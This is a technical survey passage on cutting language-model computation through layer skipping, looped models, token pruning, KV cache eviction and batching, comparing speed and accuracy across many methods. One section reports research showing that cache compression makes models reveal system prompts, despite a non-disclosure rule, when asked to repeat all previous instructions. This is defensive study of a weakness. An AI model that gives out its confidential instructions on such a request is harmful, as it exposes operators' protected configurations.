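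To decide which tokens skip a sublayer, the system averages each token's gate values there into one number and ranks the tokens by it. With a budget of 80%, the lowest-ranked fifth skip the sublayer. During training, the budget falls gradually from 100% to 80% so that the model adapts to skipped sublayers. The system copies a skipped token's keys and values from the layer below. This takes less computation than FlexiDepth's method, but the copied keys and values were computed with another layer's matrices, a shortcut that was very harmful in CALM.

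On generated answers to math and common-sense questions, Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 31.0% without gates, 23.5% with gates but no skipping, and 22.1% with GateSkip saving 15% of the computation. GateSkip therefore kept only 71% of the accuracy of the model without gates, and most of the loss came from adding and training the gates rather than skipping. Mixture-of-Depths, fitted to the same model, scored 4.0% at the same saving.

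The results differed for an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion weights. Its score rose from 36.5% to 49.0% with gates, and stayed there when skipping saved 20% of the computation. Skipping did not cause the gain, since the score was just as high at full computation. Training on questions from the same two datasets may explain part of the gain.

GateSkip's ranking also makes one user's result depend on other users' requests. During decoding, each request contributes one token, and the system ranks all the tokens in the batch together. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested GateSkip on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 40%. GateSkip ran every sublayer when a request was alone, 63% of them in a batch of two, and about 30% in batches of 8 or 16. Quality on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 3.01 to 1.02 as the batch grew.

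### A budget for each request

AVERT lets the user choose an average depth for each request. Its router receives the budget Ω, a number such as 0.6, along with the token's vector. For each request, training adds the penalty

|average share of layers used − Ω|

The budget applies to the average over all routed tokens in the answer, so a token that uses 12 of 32 layers and another that uses 20 together meet a budget of 50%. The prompt and the first two decoding steps always use every layer. In one response with a budget of 60%, individual tokens used between 2 and 31 layers, and the average was 61.3%. Of 480 responses, 460 came within two percentage points of their budgets, and none missed by more than 7.5 points.

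Like Mixture-of-Depths, AVERT stores no keys or values for skipped tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that storing them can improve quality, while omitting them saves memory and usually time at low budgets. The choice also affects whether a method works with existing serving systems. Da and colleagues explain that systems that store the cache in pages and reuse it for repeated prompts assume every layer has written its own entry for every token.

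A model can keep to its budget and still answer poorly. With Llama-3.1-8B, AVERT's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 42.5% at a 100% budget to 2.0% at a 40% budget.

### Repeated layers

A router can also send a vector through the same layer more than once. In *Dr.LLM* (2025), routers added to a frozen model choose whether to skip each layer, run it once or repeat it. They make each choice for the whole sequence rather than for individual tokens. A search procedure first finds good combinations of layers for about 4,000 examples, and the routers then learn to reproduce those choices instead of being trained with a penalty on computation.

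Looped models are designed to apply the same group of layers several times. For example, a model with three layers can run them in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. It has fewer weights than a nine-layer model but does the same amount of computation. Most looped models repeat a complete layer or stack of layers, according to *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The model in that paper repeats only the part that mixes information between tokens, running it four times, and runs the feed-forward part once. This reduces the arithmetic in the weight matrices by 43% compared with repeating both. Every token gets the same four repetitions, so the amount of computation is known in advance.

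Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, let the number of passes differ between tokens. In the version that worked best, a router scores the tokens before each pass r, and the highest-scoring ones continue:

new h = h + g_r f(h) if the score g_r is in the top k for this pass

new h = h otherwise

Here f is the shared group of layers. Only tokens chosen for one pass can be chosen for the next. With three passes, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the third, for an average of two passes per token. As in Mixture-of-Depths, the router gets its training signal through the factor g_r, and an additional loss trains it to choose tokens without seeing later ones.

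Another version assigns each token a number of passes at the start:

number of passes = the option with the highest router score

This choice needs only the token's own vector, so it works during generation. But tokens may be spread unevenly across the options, so training needs a balancing loss to keep too many from choosing the same one. With equal training computation, this version averaged 40.0% on a set of standard tests, compared with 42.6% for the top-k version.

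The model can cache keys and values in two ways. Each pass can store them only for the tokens that take it, and later tokens in that pass then attend only to those. With three passes, this needs two thirds of the memory of an ordinary model's cache. Alternatively, all passes can reuse the keys and values from the first, which every token takes. That reduces the memory to a third, but each pass must still read entries for the whole text. In the top-k version, this reuse lowered the average score from 42.6% to 41.9%.

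With the same training FLOPs, a two-pass model with 167 million weights scored 43.1%, slightly above the 42.3% of an ordinary model with 315 million. The two-pass model needed less computation per token, so it trained on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When it trained on the same 20 billion tokens as the ordinary model, it still scored 42.9%. At the smallest size tested, 135 million weights, the ordinary model was better. The largest models tested corresponded to ordinary models of 1.7 billion weights.

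### Setting the depth after training

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) objects that training the router together with the model "fixes the budget in the weights". Bae and colleagues acknowledge this for their top-k version. After training, the chosen tokens scored near 1 and the others near 0, so raising k would mean choosing the extra tokens from those near 0, where scores hardly differ.

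Logan trained a looped model without a router. Each training step used a random number of passes, eight on average, and the same number for every token. The trained model worked at many depths, with cross-entropy falling from 3.80 with one pass to 3.20 with eight and staying there up to 32. In a smaller experiment, a model always trained with four passes had a cross-entropy of 1.97 with four passes but 6.01 with one.

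A simple rule then stops each token separately. After pass i, it compares the predicted distribution p_i with the previous one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

stop when KL(p_i ‖ p_{i−1}) < ε

The operator can change ε at any time without retraining. With this rule, the model used an average of 4.94 passes to match the quality of eight. A linear router, trained on the finished model to predict whether a token's top prediction would still change, needed 7.99 passes to match that quality.

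The comparison does not settle the dispute with Mixture-of-Recursions, because Logan's router was also trained after the model rather than with it. The rule also saved no time, because the test ran every token through all passes and ignored the unneeded results. Counting passes leaves out the work of checking, since the rule needs the output head after each pass. In this model, the output matrix holds about 28 million of the 57 million weights, so each check takes about as much matrix arithmetic as using all the other weights once. The results come from one small model and one training run.

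AVERT suggests that a learned router doesn't have to be tied to one budget if it trains with many and receives the current one as input. Its router trained on budgets between 40% and 100% and can follow any of them afterward. When Zheng and colleagues removed the budget from the router's input, the model always used about 75% of its layers. But AVERT uses ordinary layers, and nobody has yet shown the same for a looped model trained from scratch.

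### Experts that return their input

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) applies the idea inside a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights. In each layer, a router selects K experts for each token. Some of the experts are ordinary feed-forward blocks, and others simply return their input, which takes no computation. The output is

Σ g_i E_i(x)

summed over the K selected experts, where

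E_i(x) = FFN_i(x) for an ordinary expert

E_i(x) = x for a zero-computation expert

The weight g_i is the router's score for the expert and gives the router its training signal, as r_i does in Mixture-of-Depths. Raposo and colleagues had already tried such "no-op" experts in 2024. These experts worked better than limiting how many tokens each expert could take, probably because the model learned to choose the empty path instead of losing an expert it had selected.

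The model uses between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion weights per token, with an average of about 27 billion. This range is consistent with a router that selects 12 experts per layer, as in a smaller model that Meituan tested. Each ordinary expert would then add about 1.06 billion weights across all layers, and an average of 8 ordinary experts per layer would give 27.1 billion. The smaller model used between 4.2 billion and 7.0 billion weights per token. With the same average computation, it had consistently lower prediction error than a model that always used 6 billion.

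Without further control, training made too little use of the zero-computation experts. Meituan therefore gives each ordinary expert a bias b_i, which the system adds to the expert's score when selecting but not when weighting its output. After each training step, the bias changes by

(μ / K) × (K_e / N − T_i / T_all)

Here N is the number of ordinary experts, K_e is the desired average number of them per token, T_i is the number of tokens sent to expert i, T_all is the number of tokens in the batch, and the constant μ sets how fast the bias adjusts. With 100 ordinary experts and a target of 8 per token, each expert should receive 8% of the tokens. If one receives 10%, its bias falls and it is selected for fewer tokens in the next step. The zero-computation experts need no correction because they take the selections that remain once the ordinary experts meet their targets.

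After about 20 billion training tokens, the average number of ordinary experts per token stayed within 1% of its target. The standard deviation between tokens grew to about 3 experts, so the control holds the average steady while letting the number vary from token to token. Attention runs for every token in every layer, so no keys or values are missing, but this part of the computation can't adapt.

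### Is the cost of one input known in advance?

The answer depends on where each design enforces its limit. The following comparison assumes that the length of the prompt and answer is known:

| Design | Keys and values of a skipped token | Cost known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Depths | None at that layer | Exactly with top-k selection, approximately in generation |
| FlexiDepth | Computed by the layer itself | No, between 16 and 32 full layers per token |
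| GateSkip | Copied from the layer below | No, the share depends on the batch |
| AVERT | None at that layer | Approximately, from the request's budget |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, top-k | None at that pass, or shared from the first | Exactly with top-k selection, approximately in generation |
| Mixture-of-Recursions, passes assigned at the start | None at that pass, or shared from the first | No, training balances only the average |
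| Looped model with a fixed count | Nothing skipped | Yes |
| LongCat-Flash | Always computed | No, but within a narrow range |

Where the amount of computation varies between tokens, operators can still use its range for planning. LongCat-Flash uses at most 16% more weights for a token than it does on average. In Mixture-of-Recursions with passes assigned at the start, a token can take three passes when the average is two, or 50% more.

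Over a long answer, differences in computation between single tokens partly cancel out, but differences between kinds of text do not. FlexiDepth used an average of 20.1 layers per token to repeat a list of numbers and 30.3, about 50% more, to continue a news article. LongCat-Flash's controller has a similar limitation because it adjusts the average number of experts used over large batches of mixed training text, while a single request can contain only the kind of text that uses more experts.

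## How does a model drop input tokens, and what is lost when it drops the wrong ones?

A pruned token is removed from every later layer, whereas a token that skips a layer can be processed again at the next one. Most pruning methods for long prompts run all the tokens through the first layers, score each token, and pass only the highest-scoring ones to the remaining layers. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the scores and at which layer they prune.

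### Scores based on attention

The attention sublayer already computes numbers that can serve as a measure of importance. It has several heads, which are parallel versions of the same computation with separate weights. In each head, token i divides its attention among the tokens it can see, and α_ij is the share that goes to token j. The average attention that token j receives from N tokens is

s_j = (1/N) Σ_i α_ij

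also averaged over the heads. PoWER-BERT and Learned Token Pruning both drop the tokens that receive little attention.

In BERT, every token attends to the whole text. In a model that generates text, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so those near the end of a prompt receive attention from few others, and averaging the attention each token receives would rank them too low. FastKV and SlimInfer count only the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt, which are closest to the answer. Patel and colleagues ran both on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. FastKV scored the tokens about halfway through the model, using the attention from the last 8. It then replaced each token's score with the highest score in a window that included the token and its three neighbors on either side, which favors short passages over isolated words. SlimInfer scored blocks of 64 tokens and pruned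 in three stages. With a final budget of 1,000 tokens, it would keep 3,000 at the first stage, 1,500 at the second and 1,000 at the third.

Pruning halfway through can at most double the speed of prefill, because all tokens still pass through the first half of the layers. Pruning earlier would save more, but attention in the early layers is a poor indicator of which tokens matter. When Patel and colleagues moved FastKV's pruning step to the second layer, heavy pruning lowered its accuracy. Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *ZOO-Prune* (2025) that attention scores are also often unstable across layers and heads, and that in images they tend to concentrate on the background and select several tokens with the same content.

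### Learning the score

TokenGate, the method of Patel and colleagues, learns its score from the task and can therefore prune much earlier. In Qwen3-1.7B, the gate sits inside the second layer, between the attention sublayer and the MLP. A small scoring network reads each token's normalized vector at that point and returns a single number r_j. The gate divides this number by the root mean square of all the numbers in the prompt:

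b_j = r_j / √(mean of r²)

The K tokens with the highest b_j continue through the model. Some tokens, such as those in the user's question, can be exempt from this selection. They get a score of 0 and always continue.

Selecting the top K blocks the training signal, as it does in Mixture-of-Depths. Instead of multiplying a layer's output by the score, TokenGate uses the score in the attention of all later layers:

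α_ij = exp(z_ij) g_j / Σ_m exp(z_im) g_m

Here z_ij measures how well token i's query matches token j's key, and the sum covers the kept tokens up to i. The gate value g_j is a softmax of the scores b, so raising b_j by 1 multiplies token j's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. Training raises a token's score if more attention to it reduces the prediction error, and lowers the score if more attention increases the error. The scoring network initially returns 0 for every token, so all gate values are equal and cancel out, and training begins with ordinary attention over the kept tokens.

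The full version has two refinements. Each head learns how strongly the scores should count. Each head also corrects for the smaller number of tokens, since attention becomes more concentrated when it has fewer tokens to choose from. It multiplies the values inside the softmax by a learned factor times

log m / log p

where p is the token's original position and m is its place among the kept tokens. For the 250th kept token, originally at position 8,000, this ratio is 0.61, which spreads the attention more evenly.

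A dropped token takes no part in later attention, so with pruning alone, its score has almost no chance to recover. Training therefore runs the later layers twice for each example, once with all tokens and once with only K of them, where K is random and at most half the total, and averages the two prediction errors. The run with all tokens gives every score a training signal. Varying K prepares the model for different amounts of pruning, so the operator can choose K later without retraining. Each training step takes 1.3 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, but training needed fewer steps on four of the five tasks.

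### How much faster TokenGate is

Patel and colleagues compared TokenGate with the same model fine-tuned in the usual way. At equal accuracy, TokenGate reduced the time to first token by a factor of 1.4 to 11.3 across the five tasks, and peak memory during prefill by a factor of 1.5 to 3.4. The best competing pruning method took 1.2 to 6.4 times as long as TokenGate. They measured these times on one A100 GPU, processing one request at a time.

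The 11.3-fold speedup comes from a needle-in-a-haystack test. The model reads 16,000 tokens of essays that contain one hidden sentence about the best thing to do in some city, then answers a question about that city. In one example the gate kept 64 of 15,843 tokens, including 21 of the 24 in the hidden sentence. The training examples used the same sentence with other cities, so the gate could learn to recognize it. Pruning is harder when a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a test of this kind, prefill was 3.0 times as fast at 95% of the full accuracy.

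The speedup leveled off at 13.0 in longer haystacks, for both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. A gate in this position can make prefill at most about 14 times as fast, because attention takes up most of the time in very long prompts and all tokens still pass through 2 of the 28 attention sublayers.

The method also worked in Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces attention with a recurrent component in three of every four layers. On a haystack of 32,000 tokens, the time to first token was 3.8 times shorter at equal accuracy. But both models have only about 2 billion weights, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B separately for each of the five tasks. The results do not show whether one gate could handle the mixed requests that a chatbot receives, or whether the gains would carry over to much larger models.

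Comparisons with random selection help explain the gains. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained gate was far more accurate than random selection in the same model at every budget. It also did much better than FastKV's scores applied at the same layer. But random selection worked better in the TokenGate model than in the model fine-tuned without pruning, so training had also made the rest of the model more tolerant of missing tokens. As Patel and colleagues suggest, it probably did this by changing how information is spread across tokens.

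### Which tokens the gate keeps

The kept tokens differ greatly between tasks. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the gate kept names and years. For code completion, most of the kept tokens were commas, empty brackets and other punctuation, which may help the later layers track how the files are organized.

For news summaries, the gate kept mostly function words such as "the" and "of" and scattered words for events, but too few names and places. One article described a man accused of robbing two banks in Alberta. With 256 of the 1,947 tokens kept, the model wrote a fluent summary that cut off the man's surname and moved the robbery to Winnipeg. A score such as ROUGE penalizes a wrong name no more than any other wrong word, although a wrong name can make a summary harmful.

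In a medical example, the model had to list the adverse reactions described in a case report. It listed two of the five in the reference answer when given the full context, and one when given the pruned context.

### Choosing tokens before knowing the question

TokenGate scores each document token from that token's own vector, which can contain information only about the text before it. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the question came before the documents, so the vectors could already reflect it. If the question came last, TokenGate would have to score the documents without it. FastKV can use a question at the end of the prompt because it scores tokens by the attention they receive from the last positions.

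Both approaches choose which tokens to keep before any later question is known. Suppose a user uploads a contract and asks about the price, and the model prunes the clause on termination. If the user then asks how to end the contract, most of the model's layers have no keys or values for that clause. By default, TokenGate caches the whole document in the first two layers but only the selected tokens in the other 26. All five of its tests use a single request per prompt, so they can't detect this loss.

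A system can bring dropped tokens back by recomputing them. LazyLLM and SlimInfer do this during decoding, and *Probe and Skip* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that it slows generation substantially. As with tokens that exited early, the system has to run each dropped token through the layers it missed, up to the layer where it is needed. This moves work from prefill to decoding, where it delays the output tokens. If the system eventually recomputes most of the dropped tokens, pruning saves almost no work.

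### Skipping first and pruning later

Probe and Skip needs no training. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts dropping tokens only at layer 10 of 32. From then on, each sublayer processes some of the tokens, and the rest skip it.

To select tokens for attention, the system ranks the remaining tokens at each layer by how much attention the last prompt token gives them. This requires the keys of all remaining tokens but only the last token's query. Only the highest-ranked tokens go through the full attention computation. An experiment by Wu and colleagues supports using the last token for the ranking. Accuracy hardly changed when they stopped the attention updates of all other tokens in the deeper layers, but it dropped sharply when they stopped the last token's updates as well. Deep attention therefore seems to mainly collect information in the last token, which is also why a model can lose so many prompt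 tokens at this depth and still answer well.

A much smaller approximation of the MLP estimates how far the MLP would move each token's vector. The system multiplies this estimate by the token's attention score and runs the MLP only on the tokens with the highest products. When 40% of tokens skipped the MLP in all the deep layers, adding the estimate raised the average score on LongBench, a set of 17 long-text tests, from 46.31 to 46.85.

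The method still prunes, but in stages, permanently removing the tokens with the lowest attention scores at the end of each group of layers. Keeping every token available instead lowered the average from 47.80 to 46.11. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant tokens, which in large numbers spread attention thinly and make the important ones harder to identify.

They compared the methods on LongBench using two models:

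| Method | Llama-3.1-8B score | Speedup to first token | Qwen-2.5-7B score | Speedup to first token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-depth model | 47.98 | 1.00× | 47.76 | 1.00× |
| LazyLLM | 47.13 | 1.63× | 45.48 | 1.28× |
| SlimInfer | 47.56 | 1.62× | 47.43 | 1.34× |
| Probe and Skip | 47.80 | 1.68× | 47.50 | 1.36× |

The advantage over SlimInfer in these figures is small, and the main difference is in decoding. Probe and Skip stores keys and values only for the tokens that a layer processes, which reduces the cache by 58.6% for a 32,000-token prompt. At that length, the first token arrived 2.46 times as fast and the complete response 2.29 times as fast. But the responses in this test had only 16 tokens, so the second figure also mostly reflects prefill.

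### Image tokens and lost positions

Models that accept images turn each image into tokens and process them together with the text. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, which gives 576 tokens, while the question about it may have only a dozen. Many patches look alike, so images seem well suited to pruning.

After heavy pruning, models can still answer general questions about an image but may no longer be able to locate objects in it. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used RefCOCO, a test of visual grounding in which the model receives a description of an object and returns its coordinates. Pruning lowered LLaVA's accuracy on this test from 56.14% to 15.34%. Removing 1% of the image tokens, or about 3 of 256, lowered MiniGPT-v2's accuracy from 87.35% to 18.58%, but the same pruning lowered its accuracy on GQA, a general test of questions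 about images, by less than one point.

Chien and colleagues traced this collapse, which three missing patches can't explain, to the position numbers that the language model uses to place each token. After pruning, the usual procedure renumbers the remaining tokens from the beginning. If pruning drops 100 of the first 300 tokens in LLaVA's grid, patch 301 becomes number 201, the position of a patch about four rows higher. Some methods also pass on the tokens in order of score, which scrambles the image further.

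To separate these errors from the loss of content, the researchers introduced each error without removing any tokens. Either error alone reduced accuracy on RefCOCO but hardly changed it on GQA. The model can't easily correct the position numbers from the image, because the patches' vectors retain little information about where the patches were. A simple classifier identified a patch's position with 98% accuracy after the first layer of LLaVA's image encoder, but with only 2.6% accuracy at the layer whose output goes to the language model.

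The repair is to let each remaining token keep its original number, which requires no training and no extra computation. It raised LLaVA's accuracy from 15.34% to 51.42%, about nine tenths of the original level. It recovered much less when Chien and colleagues applied it to two published pruning methods, TRIM and PruMerge+. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even smaller recovery for FastV, which prunes image tokens by attention in an early layer of the language model. All three results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on RefCOCO:

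| Pruning method | Image tokens kept | Accuracy without pruning | With new numbers | With original numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PruMerge+ | 25% | 56.1% | 3.6% | 28.7% |
| FastV | 22% | 55.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| TRIM | 21% | 56.1% | 3.2% | 17.9% |

Wrong position numbers are therefore only part of the problem. These methods discard at least three quarters of the patches, and correct numbers can't restore the missing parts of an object. A more elaborate numbering scheme that varies by layer raised FastV's result only to 7.5%.

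The other six tests in the FastV comparison covered perception, knowledge and spatial relations, and their average score fell only from 55.7 to 51.3. A developer who left out RefCOCO would see this modest loss but miss that the model could no longer locate objects.

Reading text in images is also sensitive to pruning. *FP-Prune*, a recent method by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), removes image tokens one at a time, and each time it chooses the token that is most similar to the remaining ones. For token i, with u_i as its vector scaled to length 1, the removal score is

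1 + 2 Σ_j (u_i · u_j)²

where the sum covers the other remaining tokens. This avoids keeping many copies of the same background, but the selection doesn't take the question into account. With 30% of the image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept an average of 94.8% of its original performance over eight tests. With 10%, it kept 84.8%, but the losses were very uneven. Its score on science questions fell from 88.1 to 83.1, while its score on OCRBench, a test of reading text, dropped from 85.7 to 50.8.

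Zhao and colleagues also measured how much of the relevant text in an image each method preserved. In InternVL3.5-8B with 10% of the tokens, FP-Prune covered 56% of the image regions that contained the answer's text, compared with 40% for DivPrune, which selects tokens that differ from one another as much as possible. Accuracy on questions about text in images was 61.4% with FP-Prune, 53.0% with DivPrune and 78.1% without pruning. In one example, the answer was a small red word at the bottom of the picture. FP-Prune kept all the patches showing the word, and the model answered correctly. Three competing methods kept less than 7% of the word's area, and the model answered incorrectly. None of the eight tests required an object's coordinates, so they don't show whether FP-Prune preserves grounding.

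### Evicting entries from the KV cache

KV cache eviction also discards tokens, but only after the model has processed the prompt through all its layers. The system then deletes some of the stored keys and values, which saves memory but does not reduce the computation in prefill. An evicted token can pass information to later tokens in every layer before its entries are deleted, whereas a pruned token can do so only up to the layer where the model drops it. Many eviction methods select tokens separately for each attention head, so a token deleted from one head's cache may remain in another's.

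In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how much it matters which cache entries are deleted when a model writes a long chain of reasoning. Their method always keeps the prompt and, when the cache is full, deletes other entries at random, independently in each head. They tested it on four models and six sets of math, science and coding problems, mostly with about a quarter of the usual cache. In the main comparison, it did significantly better than methods that score entries to choose which to delete in 31 of 60 cases, and significantly worse in one.

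The results for Qwen3-4B on MATH500, a set of math problems, show what made the difference. With the full cache, accuracy was 93.9%:

| Entries kept | Prompt not protected | Prompt protected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% |
| Most recent | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| SnapKV, by recent attention | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| R-KV, by recent attention and lack of duplication | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| VaSE, by the size range of the values and recent attention | 80.9% | 81.2% |

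SnapKV did worse mostly because it deleted the problem the model was supposed to solve. When every method kept the prompt, random selection was the most accurate. The strongest competitor, TriAttention, always keeps the prompt and reached 86.4%. Random selection also needs no scoring and produced 32 to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention when generating 32,000 tokens. The best result was still 6.5 points below the full cache.

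Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A model that reasons at length repeats the intermediate results it still needs, and each attention head keeps its own copy of every token. When they planted a fact in the text, the model almost never retrieved it if only one head's cache kept it, but almost always did if several did. A good score for choosing which tokens to drop should help most with facts that appear only once.

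This also explains why random selection did so much worse than the trained gate in TokenGate's test. The answer to a question about a long document may appear in a single sentence, and pruning removes a token from all heads of all later layers at once, so neither form of redundancy is then available. The one case in which random eviction was significantly worse is consistent with this explanation. It involved coding problems, where prompts averaged 557 tokens and the longest took up as much as half of the cache, so protecting a long prompt left little room for the reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, TriAttention reached 83.4% on these problems and random eviction reached 80.6%.

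### Instructions that disappear

A prompt often contains several instructions, and eviction can remove one while leaving another almost intact. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Each prompt contained a rule not to disclose the instructions, followed by a task, such as answering in a certain format. They compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a request that the task applied to or asked it to repeat its instructions.

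As the system deleted more entries, the models increasingly revealed their instructions when a request simply asked for all previous instructions. They still carried out the task well, so a test of the task alone would have missed this failure. At very high compression the leakage declined, but only because the models had lost the text of the instructions.

When the task came first and the rule against disclosure second, performance on the task fell quickly instead. The methods deleted far more entries from one part than from the other. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps only the entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so an instruction early in the prompt loses most of its entries.

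Chen and colleagues propose giving each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. If the whole prompt has n tokens, the cache has room for b of them, and an instruction has n_X tokens, that instruction keeps

b_X = b × n_X / n

With a 60-token rule, a 140-token task and room for 100 tokens, equal treatment keeps 30 tokens from the rule and 70 from the task. The original method then selects the entries within each part. The researchers averaged the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama3, equal treatment improved this score by 0.22 with StreamingLLM, 0.05 with SnapKV and less than 0.01 with H2O, which keeps the entries that have received the most attention.

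Deleting entries at similar rates from both parts of the prompt is not enough. K-Norm, which scores entries by the size of their keys, already did this but often chose the wrong entries, so it performed poorly and leaked instructions. Manually protecting the words "do not disclose" and the prescribed refusal from deletion also reduced leakage, with little loss in task performance. Both remedies require someone to identify the separate instructions in advance, which is easier in a fixed system prompt than in a conversation.

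Another option is to keep the full cache for requests where eviction looks dangerous, as the gate in *PAGE* (2026) does. On a task that needed more information than the reduced cache could hold, the gate lowered SnapKV's rate of harmful evictions from 75% to 2.6%. Requests that keep everything use more memory, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same average cache size. In that comparison, PAGE was 3 to 19 points more accurate than SnapKV when the average size was more than about a third of the full cache, and less accurate below that. The memory saving also shrinks when several requests share a batch and the system reserves the same amount of memory for each, because a single request that keeps the full cache raises the amount reserved for all of them. In a batch of 16, almost none of the saving remained.

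## Does less computation mean faster answers?

FlexiDepth decodes more slowly than the original Llama-3-8B even though it skips 8 of the 32 layers on average. When Da and colleagues timed it in September 2026, it was 21.0% slower with one request at a time and 14.6% slower with eight. Both models generated 256 tokens for each of 100 prompts, so the difference isn't due to longer answers. FlexiDepth's developers had also reported no gain in throughput on existing GPUs.

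For a single request, running the routers takes more time than skipping layers saves. When eight requests are processed together, at least one request needs each of almost all the layers, so few layers can be skipped for the whole batch.

### Overhead in a small model

Overhead can also cancel the savings in a text classifier. *Efficient Adaptive Transformer* (Miller, 2025) combined three methods in a model described as having six layers. The model drops 30% of the tokens after layer 2 and 30% of the rest after layer 4, restricts most attention to nearby tokens, and can exit at layer 4. It was slower on all three language tests than BERT, which processes every token in all 12 of its layers. It took 16 to 18 milliseconds to classify the sentiment of a sentence, compared with 10 for BERT and about 6 for DistilBERT, an ordinary six-layer model. Its accuracy was about the same as DistilBERT's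 and two points below BERT's.

Miller argues that a model with so few layers can't save enough time to offset the pruning and exit checks. But the logs show an average of more than 11 layers per input, which is impossible in a six-layer model. If the model actually had 12 layers, hardly any inputs exited early, and the checks added time while nearly all the layers still ran. Accuracy was only about 38% on a test with three possible answers, close to guessing, so the model had problems beyond its speed. The study is therefore weak evidence about six-layer models, but it shows that a model can drop half its tokens and still take longer.

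### One token can hold up a batch

In large models, batching is the main reason that running time falls by less than computation does. Liu and colleagues measured Llama 2 70B on an Nvidia GB200 chip. One decoding step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 milliseconds with 47. Each additional request added about 0.09 milliseconds to a fixed time of about 24 milliseconds, most of which is spent reading the weights. Letting one request skip some of the layers saves only part of that 0.09 milliseconds.

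Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, describe the time for one pass through a group of layers as

t = δ + γN_b + αN_c

Here N_b is the number of tokens in the batch, and N_c is the number of cached tokens they attend to. The constant δ is the time to read the layers' weights, γ is the computing time per token, and α is the time to read one cached token. When a token exits early, the second and third terms shrink, but the first disappears only if every token in the batch exits.

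If each token exits early with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all N tokens in a batch exit early at the same step is p^N. With p = 0.9, that is 43% for a batch of 8, 18.5% for 16 and about 0.1% for 64. If even one token continues, the hardware has to read the later layers' weights.

*HELIOS* (Kumar, Nag and colleagues, 2025) found that existing early-exit systems process one request at a time by default, because a batch has to wait for its slowest token. In its tests of OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, 74% of tokens exited after layer 6, 5% exited after layer 12, and 21% used all the layers. Tokens used about 10 layers on average, so a request running alone could save more than half the computation. In a batch of eight, if exits were independent, at least one token would need all 24 layers in 85% of steps. Early exit also saves no memory, because the system has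 to keep all the weights loaded for the tokens that need them.

### Forced exits

A simple way to keep a batch together is to make all its tokens exit or all continue. Liu and colleagues compared three such rules in batches of 64 requests, using the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B and the exit after layer 15 from their single-request test. The accuracy figures are for GSM8K and for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The middle columns refer to BBH:

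| Policy | Tokens that exited | Forced exits | BBH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-depth model | – | – | 46.8% | 26.4% |
| Early exit, one request at a time | 50.1% | – | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| Exit only if all tokens meet the rule | 0.1% | 0% | 46.2% | 25.2% |
| Exit if more than half meet it | 91.9% | 28.4% | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| Exit if any token meets it | 100% | 29.8% | 8.8% | 2.0% |

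Requiring consensus preserves accuracy but saves almost nothing, because almost no tokens exit early. Majority voting makes 28% of tokens exit before they meet the exit rule themselves, and accuracy on BBH falls by 30 points compared with running each request alone. Each wrong token becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer. The exit rule does not detect the damage, and the model apparently became more confident as its text got worse. When a single token was enough to make the batch exit, about 70% of tokens met the rule on their own, up from 50% when requests ran alone.

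Kumar and colleagues are more optimistic about ignoring the threshold. In OPT-6.7B, at least 85% of tokens had the same top prediction at layer 9 as at layer 32, regardless of confidence. Their system, HELIOS, therefore loads only the first part of a model, and loads more layers or switches to another model if too many tokens miss the threshold. This freed enough memory for batches 3.7 times as large on average, with comparable accuracy. But up to 15% of the layer 9 predictions differed, and in the LayerSkip model, forcing 17% of tokens to exit early was enough to ruin the answers on GSM8K. The damage from a forced exit depends on the model and on whether later steps build on the wrong token.

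Forced exits also make one user's answer depend on other users' requests. Suppose a user asks a math question while most of the batch is copying text. The other tokens meet the exit rule, and the math token has to exit with them. In a batch of harder requests, the same token might go through all 40 layers and turn out differently. A developer who tests one request at a time would measure 43.0% on BBH, even though users get 13.2%.

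GateSkip has a similar problem because it ranks tokens across the whole batch. AVERT's router treats each request separately, so requests with different budgets can also share a batch. Zheng and colleagues found that mixing budgets reduced decoding time per token by 4.3 to 21.2% when sorting requests by budget would have left batches partly empty, but made little difference when the separate batches were full.

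### Grouping tokens within a layer

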